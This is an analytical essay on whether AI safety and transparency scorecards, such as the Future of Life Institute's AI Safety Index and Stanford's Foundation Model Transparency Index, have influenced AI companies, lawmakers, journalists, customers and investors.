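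Ranking Digital Rights' longer record is mixed. By 2019 most of the companies it graded had improved to some degree, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ranking Digital Rights 2019 index finds tech companies 'still failing'*, though most still failed to anticipate and limit the harm their decisions did to human rights. In 2025 Ranking Digital Rights published its first evaluation of the biggest platforms in three years and found them stagnating, with some retreating from transparency entirely. X, formerly Twitter, fell to seventh after long holding first place. Elon Musk's purchase of the company in 2022 probably explains the fall better than anything the graders did, but years at the top of the ranking did not prevent it.

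Campaigners will probably find the AI Safety Index easier to use, since anyone can quote a letter grade. But Ranking Digital Rights based its criteria on United Nations principles and those of an association whose members include Google and Facebook, so those companies could hardly reject the standard as foreign to them. Graders of AI companies have to supply more of the standard themselves, which makes a bad grade easier to dispute. Kogen also warns that a ranking based on disclosure could lend legitimacy to a company with clear policies and harmful practices. The study is therefore better evidence of what the Transparency Index might achieve than of whether safety grades change how companies test or release models.

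### Which companies take part

Companies also show something of their attitude to a scorecard by whether they cooperate with it. Five of nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the July 2026 index, and for the first time xAI did not. Seven companies filed reports with the Transparency Index in 2025, down from 14 in 2024. The table shows six developers that both groups have graded.

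| Company | Filed with the Transparency Index in 2024 | Filed in 2025 | First answered the safety survey | Answered for July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | December 2025 | Yes |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the safety survey) | Yes | Yes | December 2025 | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | July 2026 | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Never | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | July 2025 | Yes |
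| xAI | Not graded | No | December 2024 | No |

In late 2025 Anthropic answered the safety survey for the first time but did not file a transparency report, while Meta filed a report but ignored the survey. Neither company can have objected to graders in general, since each cooperated with the scorecard on which it looked better. Anthropic led the safety index but had a middling transparency score, and Meta had a D for safety but had scored above average for transparency. The pattern ended when Meta, after getting another D, answered the next safety survey.

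Little evidence suggests that a bad grade makes a company withdraw. Of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions of the transparency index, Amazon, Google and OpenAI scored lowest in 2024, and all three filed again in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral, which did not file again, had scored higher. Z.ai and Meta scored slightly lower than xAI in the December 2025 safety index, and both answered the next survey. Meta did not answer the survey that followed its F in 2024, but it had not answered before the F either. With so few companies, though, a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed.

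The Future of Life Institute does not report why xAI did not respond. The institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company, so xAI may have had no one responsible for responding.

Two of the companies that declined to file with the Transparency Index in 2025 gave reasons. One reason was that the team was too busy, which outsiders cannot check. The other was that this sort of transparency did not suit a company selling to other businesses. That is hard to reconcile with the results, because the top three companies all sell mainly to businesses and all filed reports. A company that declined because it expected a low score would have had no reason to admit it.

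Companies can also avoid a score by declining to file. Wan and colleagues gave no score to ten of the 16 companies that did not file in 2025, including Microsoft and Stability AI. A smaller developer could reasonably guess that the graders would leave it out if it did not file, though a well-known one such as Anthropic or xAI could not rely on this.

### What companies and their staff say about the grades

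Mistral, which came last in July 2026 with an F, told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own. The company argued that customers who download its models can decide how to adapt them and build in the safety controls they need. It added that a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is also a risk.

The complaint has some basis. One of the nine indicators for current harms is whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the model. But if a reviewer weighted the nine indicators equally, an A instead of an F on this one would have added only about 0.07 to Mistral's overall score of 0.33, and it would still have come last. Not all of Mistral's models are open, and it also lost marks for things unrelated to open weights, such as its lack of a safety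 framework and its leaders' tendency, in the reviewers' view, to play down the risks of frontier AI.

Mistral's defence is also a sales pitch, because the freedom to adapt a model is a large part of what the company offers customers. The statement shows that an F can draw a public reply from a company that had ignored the graders' questions, but it contains no promise to change anything.

There is even less evidence from inside the companies. The Transparency Index team expects its work to "empower" employees who want more openness, because it gives them concrete targets to point to. That is plausible, and it may be the most important way a scorecard could influence a company without leaving any public trace. But no employee of a frontier developer seems to have described publicly, under their own name, using a grade to win an argument with a manager. This could happen often and still go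 unreported, because confidentiality agreements may cover such discussions and a safety team that embarrasses its managers may find them harder to persuade next time.

Companies also have reasons not to say that a grader influenced them. A company that credits a grader with a new policy admits that it should have had the policy earlier, and it invites further demands. It looks better if it presents the policy as its own idea. Some companies told the Transparency Index team that they took part in 2024 because customers had asked about transparency. This is among the more credible explanations on record, because it gives customers some of the credit for the companies' cooperation and the team therefore had little to gain from reporting it.

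To get better testimony about companies' promises to governments, Wang and colleagues suggest that a company publish a report six months after making a commitment. The report would say what the company had done about each part and, in particular, whether it had done anything it would not have done anyway. The Future of Life Institute could easily ask in its survey whether a company's last grade had led it to do anything it would not have done otherwise. Companies might flatter the institute or deny that it had any influence, but outsiders could check an answer that named a particular document or test.

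### What the graders think they have achieved

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, made the boldest claim, telling Axios in July 2026 that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". The article does not name the companies or describe the discussions. Nobody else can assess the claim without those details, and Tegmark has an obvious interest in the index's success, though he may well know of real cases that he cannot describe without exposing his sources.

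He also pointed out that more than half of the companies had taken part, after little or no interest at first. "It shows that they care," he said. Participation has risen, although Meta's first reply came in the same edition as xAI's first refusal. It is less clear what the companies care about, since answering can raise a company's grade and a company that cared only about its grade would also answer.

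Tegmark described the aim more gently when the first edition came out. "The purpose of this is not to shame anybody," he told *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. But the institute relies on "reputational pressure", which is unlikely to feel much different from shame to a company that gets an F.

Siméon Campos of SaferAI has been more modest, at least in his remarks to journalists. He told Semafor in July 2025 that companies at first had not even written down their plans, which implies that they have since improved. But SaferAI's ratings can explain only part of that improvement, since companies pledged at Seoul to write safety frameworks before the first ratings came out. The graders were not satisfied. Perrigo (2025) reported in *TIME* that month that two new studies had found "unacceptable" levels of risk management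 at the leading companies. This finding makes it harder for graders to claim influence, but it also helps them argue that their work is still needed, so it is only partly against their interest.

Wan and colleagues make the narrower and more believable claim that companies developed internal processes for preparing their 2024 reports. The Transparency Index team was in a position to know, because it had spent several months talking to employees at many of the companies about how they decide what to disclose. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* also acknowledges that explaining why companies change is "notoriously difficult", since they rarely give their reasons and usually have several.

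These processes may not last. Four companies that filed reports in 2024 did not file again when the team asked.

Graders can also go on to work for AI companies. Kevin Klyman, who helped to write the 2025 edition, took a job at Google in October of that year. The team had already finalised the scores, Klyman had no further part in the project, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. Moves like this could bring a grader's ideas into a company more effectively than a published score, but the prospect of such a job also gives graders a reason to avoid offending a future employer.

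### The end of AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman was the grader who most openly doubted the grades. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post that introduced the rebuilt AI Lab Watch in 2025, Stein-Perlman wrote, "I don't feel great about the numbers", and called the site mostly a collection of information. When a reader asked why it then displayed so many numbers, Stein-Perlman answered that they conveyed real information and were much better than any existing substitute. Another reader asked what a score of 37% or 100% would mean. Stein-Perlman had no institution to defend and nothing to gain from criticizing the scorecard, so these doubts deserve some weight. However, they concern how well the numbers measure safety, not whether companies respond to them.

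Stein-Perlman did not design the site to attract wide attention. In a discussion of the 2024 launch, Stein-Perlman said that a scorecard with that aim would be simpler, use more widely accepted criteria, and focus less on existential risk. It would also need the backing of a credible organisation and scores from recognised experts. Stein-Perlman expected someone else to produce one soon. The Future of Life Institute did so about seven months later, though its scorecard kept existential safety as a domain.

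Companies could also easily ignore a lone critic. After xAI published its finished safety framework in August 2025, Stein-Perlman called it "dreadful" and sent the critique to subscribers of the *AI Lab Watch* newsletter, noting that xAI had not replied. xAI was then still answering the Future of Life Institute's surveys. The institute could lower xAI's grade for not answering, while Stein-Perlman could generate much less publicity.

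In September 2025 Stein-Perlman announced on the AI Lab Watch site that he was no longer maintaining it and might return or hand it over to someone else. He gave no reason there. His profile on a discussion forum now describes him as researching where donors should give money and lists AI Lab Watch as earlier work. He may have concluded that grading companies did little good, or he may simply have found something else to do, which can be enough to end an unfunded project run by one person.

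## Whether customers, investors, journalists and lawmakers act on the grades

Companies rarely explain whether a grade influenced them, but some groups that could pressure them leave better records. Lawmakers publish bills and committee analyses, and journalists publish stories. Customers, investors and job candidates mostly decide in private.

### The European Union's AI Act

Wan and colleagues claim that the 2023 edition of the Transparency Index was "incorporated into" both the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and a bill in the US Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act.

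The dates are evidence against the European half of this claim. The European Parliament agreed its position on the Act, including disclosure duties for developers of foundation models, in June 2023, four months before the first edition of the index came out. At that stage the law was shaping the grades, since the Stanford centre behind the index graded companies against the draft law one day after the Parliament's decision. Stanford CRFM's *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (2023) reported that the companies largely did not comply.

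The index did play a part in the final negotiations. Talks had stalled, partly because France, Germany and Italy wanted companies to regulate themselves under minimal requirements. On 1 December 2023 Stanford CRFM (2023) published a compromise with an exact list of duties, and cited the index as evidence that companies were secretive. It based two of the duties on index indicators: disclosing the channels through which a company distributes its model, and reporting how the model performs on a set of risk tests. CRFM acknowledged taking the basic disclosure duties mainly from the Parliament's text.

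*Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024) later compared the final law with both texts. The law contains many elements of the Stanford proposal, including stricter rules for the most important models, but the Stanford group had borrowed that structure from Spain. The proposal and the law match more closely on copyright, which both left out of the required summary of training data, although the Parliament had included it. Negotiators may have taken this omission from Stanford, but the proposal does not attribute it to the index.

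The index gives points only for public information, while the Act mostly requires companies to inform governments and business customers. *Foundation Models and the EU AI Act* counts 31 requirements for foundation model developers. Of these, 87% require disclosure, but only one requires disclosure to the public. The index gave its creators a useful argument in the negotiations, but the Act would probably be much the same without the index.

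### Two bills in Congress

Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced the American bill on 22 December 2023, two months after the first edition of the index. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (2023) would have required the Federal Trade Commission to set disclosure standards. The commission would have considered many of the index's subjects, such as the sources and size of the training data, how workers labelled it, and how much computing power the developer used.

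The bill's text gives other reasons for acting, however. It cites three copyright lawsuits and the harm that inaccurate or biased answers can do in areas such as health and lending. Neither the text nor the sponsors' announcement, which Falls Church News-Press (2023) published, mentions the index. In the announcement, Beyer complained that foundation models were a "black box" and said that more information would help users decide whether to trust them. The bill's name is also weak evidence of the index's influence, because Stanford researchers had defined "foundation model" in 2021 and a presidential executive order had since adopted a similar definition. A congressional aide could have used the index as a checklist without crediting it, but Wan and colleagues give no details of such a case.

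The bill did not pass, and Beyer introduced a new version with two other members in March 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) drops the item on data labelling, exempts fully open-source models and raises one threshold for coverage from 30,000 monthly users to 10 million. It calls for a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training data sources, the same phrase Bommasani and colleagues use for the duty in the EU Act, so the sponsors seem to have borrowed from European law. Beyer said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* that they had also held "lots of conversations" with model developers.

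### How the Transparency Index reached California

The clearest documented case is in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts to advise on alternatives. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group published that June, calls the 2024 Transparency Index "a key resource" and uses its scores to show where companies disclose too little. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, had also cited the index's average scores in its comments on the draft report (CDT 2025).

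The next step was a new bill, SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, says the bill "seeks to implement" the experts' recommendations. The index's scores can therefore be traced into an official report, and that report's advice into a law.

The table compares the five areas in which the experts wanted more transparency with the July version of the bill.

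| Area | Average score the experts cited from the 2024 index | Duty in the July 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Where training data comes from | 32% | None |
| Risks and how companies reduce them | 47% for risks, 31% for reducing them | Publish how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks |
| Security of model weights | None | Publish cybersecurity practices |
| Testing before release | None | Publish the results of risk assessments, including outsiders' |
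| Effects on society and the economy | 15% | None |

The scores evidently did not determine what the bill covered. It imposed no duties in the lowest-scoring area, and two of the three areas where it did impose duties had no score. (California already had a separate law on training data.) Much of SB 53 also has an older source, since SB 1047 had included safety protocols, outside audits and whistleblower protection before the experts met.

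The committee's analysis quotes three sentences from the experts' paragraph on safety practices but leaves out the next one, which gives the index's scores. It does repeat the experts' argument that tobacco companies hid what they knew about cancer. The index probably strengthened the general case for a transparency law, but the committee's staff seem to have found the tobacco example more persuasive.

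Rishi Bommasani, who co-leads the index, is also the first-named author of the California report and was one of the 13 independent experts who wrote the EU's code of practice. The California report's use of the index is therefore weaker evidence of outside recognition, because an author was citing their own work. Governments may have valued the expertise Bommasani gained by grading companies more than the grades themselves.

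### Why a law can work when a grade does not

A scorecard can change what a company does even if the company ignores it, because lawmakers can act on the grades. Suppose graders find that most companies do not publish the results of outside tests. An adviser to a legislature can cite the low scores as evidence that voluntary disclosure is not working, and legislators can then pass a law requiring companies to publish the results.

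Low scores are more useful than high ones for persuading lawmakers to act. If every company had responded to the index by publishing its test results, lawmakers would have had less reason to require publication. Even if a scorecard fails to embarrass companies, it may still help change what they do by prompting a law, although this change will take longer and depend on what the law requires.

A law also gives companies a stronger reason to act than a grade does. Under the EU Act, a fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Wan and colleagues found an early sign that the EU's code affects what companies write: Google added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework, and the code lists it as a risk that companies must address. That is only a change in a document, but the Act also requires changes in practice for the models it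 classes as riskiest, such as testing them, reducing their risks and protecting them from theft. Graders might not see these changes, because a company can report them to a regulator without publishing anything.

Lawmakers can also act without a grade. In 2025 Google was late to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5, and Stanford University (2025) reports that British lawmakers scrutinised the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. Politicians may find it easier to take up a specific broken promise than a low average score across dozens of indicators.

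### What journalists report

Six news stories about the last two editions of the AI Safety Index all had headlines about failure. On the day the December 2025 edition came out, Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025) led with the finding that no leading company had adequate safeguards against catastrophic misuse or loss of control. It then reported that Anthropic had the highest overall score but a D for existential safety. Two days later, *Fortune* published Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025), whose headline reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had some of the worst grades possible.

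Coverage in July 2026 was similar. Axios led with the weakened pause commitments and gave the ranking afterwards, including Meta's rise and xAI's fall. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, named Anthropic as the top scorer in its summary but not in its headline.

News coverage that focuses on how poor all the grades are reduces the risk that the best company in a weak group will look safe. But it also gives companies little reward for coming first, because a higher grade probably won't bring them good publicity.

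Bad publicity had no consistent effect on the companies named in the *Fortune* headline. In the scorecard's next edition, Meta's score rose, while DeepSeek's and xAI's fell.

The Independent's headline *'Most harmful' AI revealed in new safety study* suggests that the index measures how much harm each company's AI does, which is only one of its six domains. Kulp also repeated a claim by Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute that companies were taking the index more seriously, with Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy as an example, although Google had not published the policy. Axios was more careful in July, telling readers that the institute campaigns on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns.

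The Future of Life Institute says that outlets including Reuters, NBC News and the *Los Angeles Times* featured the July 2025 edition of the index. Press interest seems to fade quickly, though. Of the stories with known dates, only eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) appeared more than a few days after a new edition. It came out on 9 August, about a month after the July 2026 edition. Six stories are too few to measure how fast interest drops. A weekly count of articles between editions would measure that, and would also show whether reporters return to the grades when something goes wrong at a graded company.

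### Customers

eWeek was writing for businesses that buy software. It recommended the index as a way to compare how suppliers govern themselves, but warned that a good grade does not show how a model will behave or resist attacks in a particular product. It advised buyers to ask suppliers for recent test results, plans for handling incidents, and explanations of any important change to their safety commitments. The last of these would put a company that had dropped its pause commitment in an awkward position if enough large customers asked. But eWeek was giving advice, and it cites no purchase that a grade had changed.

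Nemko Digital, a certification firm, offers similar advice based on the Transparency Index. It presents IBM's record score as a strong signal to buyers who care about compliance, and notes that IBM combines its disclosures with formal certificates. Nemko has a commercial interest in persuading buyers that disclosures and certificates matter.

Better evidence comes from the kinds of companies that score well. In the 2025 Transparency Index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers, and about five times as high on how they built their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that a business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, while an ordinary chatbot user can do little with details of the training data.

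This is a good reason to think that business customers reward disclosure. It is much weaker evidence that they reward a high score, since they could ask for the same information without a scorecard. In the advertisement that Wan and colleagues quote, IBM promises "enterprise-grade trust" but does not mention the index. Amazon's middling score also shows that having business customers does not make every supplier open.

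Governments are large customers too. The California experts argue that officials need information about a model to check it properly before they buy it, but they do not propose using a company's grade to choose between bids. Researchers could test whether grades affect such choices by asking purchasing staff to choose between real AI suppliers. All the staff would see the suppliers' price and performance, and half would also see their safety grades. The choices should include pairs of suppliers with similar grades, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and pairs with very different grades, such as OpenAI and xAI.

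### Investors, insurers and staff

Wan and colleagues hope that investors will also use the Transparency Index. Investors may already influence some of what companies disclose. Nine of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition published plans for future models or products, and the researchers think some do so to raise money for larger training runs. This suggests that investors are interested in growth, but it doesn't show whether they care how safe a company is.

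Documents with legal or financial consequences would be more informative. If a company listed a poor safety grade as a risk in its share-offering documents, its lawyers must have thought investors might care. A shareholder resolution that cited a grade would show some investors do care. The strongest evidence would be an insurer charging a company with an F more than a similar company with a C, provided the insurer was not only reacting to the first company's accident history.

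Axios, Kulp and eWeek do not mention any investor, insurer or job candidate who acted on a grade. This is weak evidence that none did, because reporters covering a new edition are unlikely to hear about private decisions made months later.

Grades probably matter more to recruits than to existing staff, who know more about the company. An engineer who resigns over weakened safety promises usually learned of the change without a scorecard, so a resignation letter about safety would not show that a scorecard had any influence. To test the effect on recruits, researchers could ask people who turned down an offer whether they knew the company's grade and whether they would have accepted without it.

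Among these audiences, the evidence is strongest for lawmakers, where it traces influence from the Transparency Index through the California experts' report to SB 53. Evidence that grades affect a company's money or staff is missing. Showing such an effect would require a documented case of a customer, investor or recruit who chose differently because of a grade.
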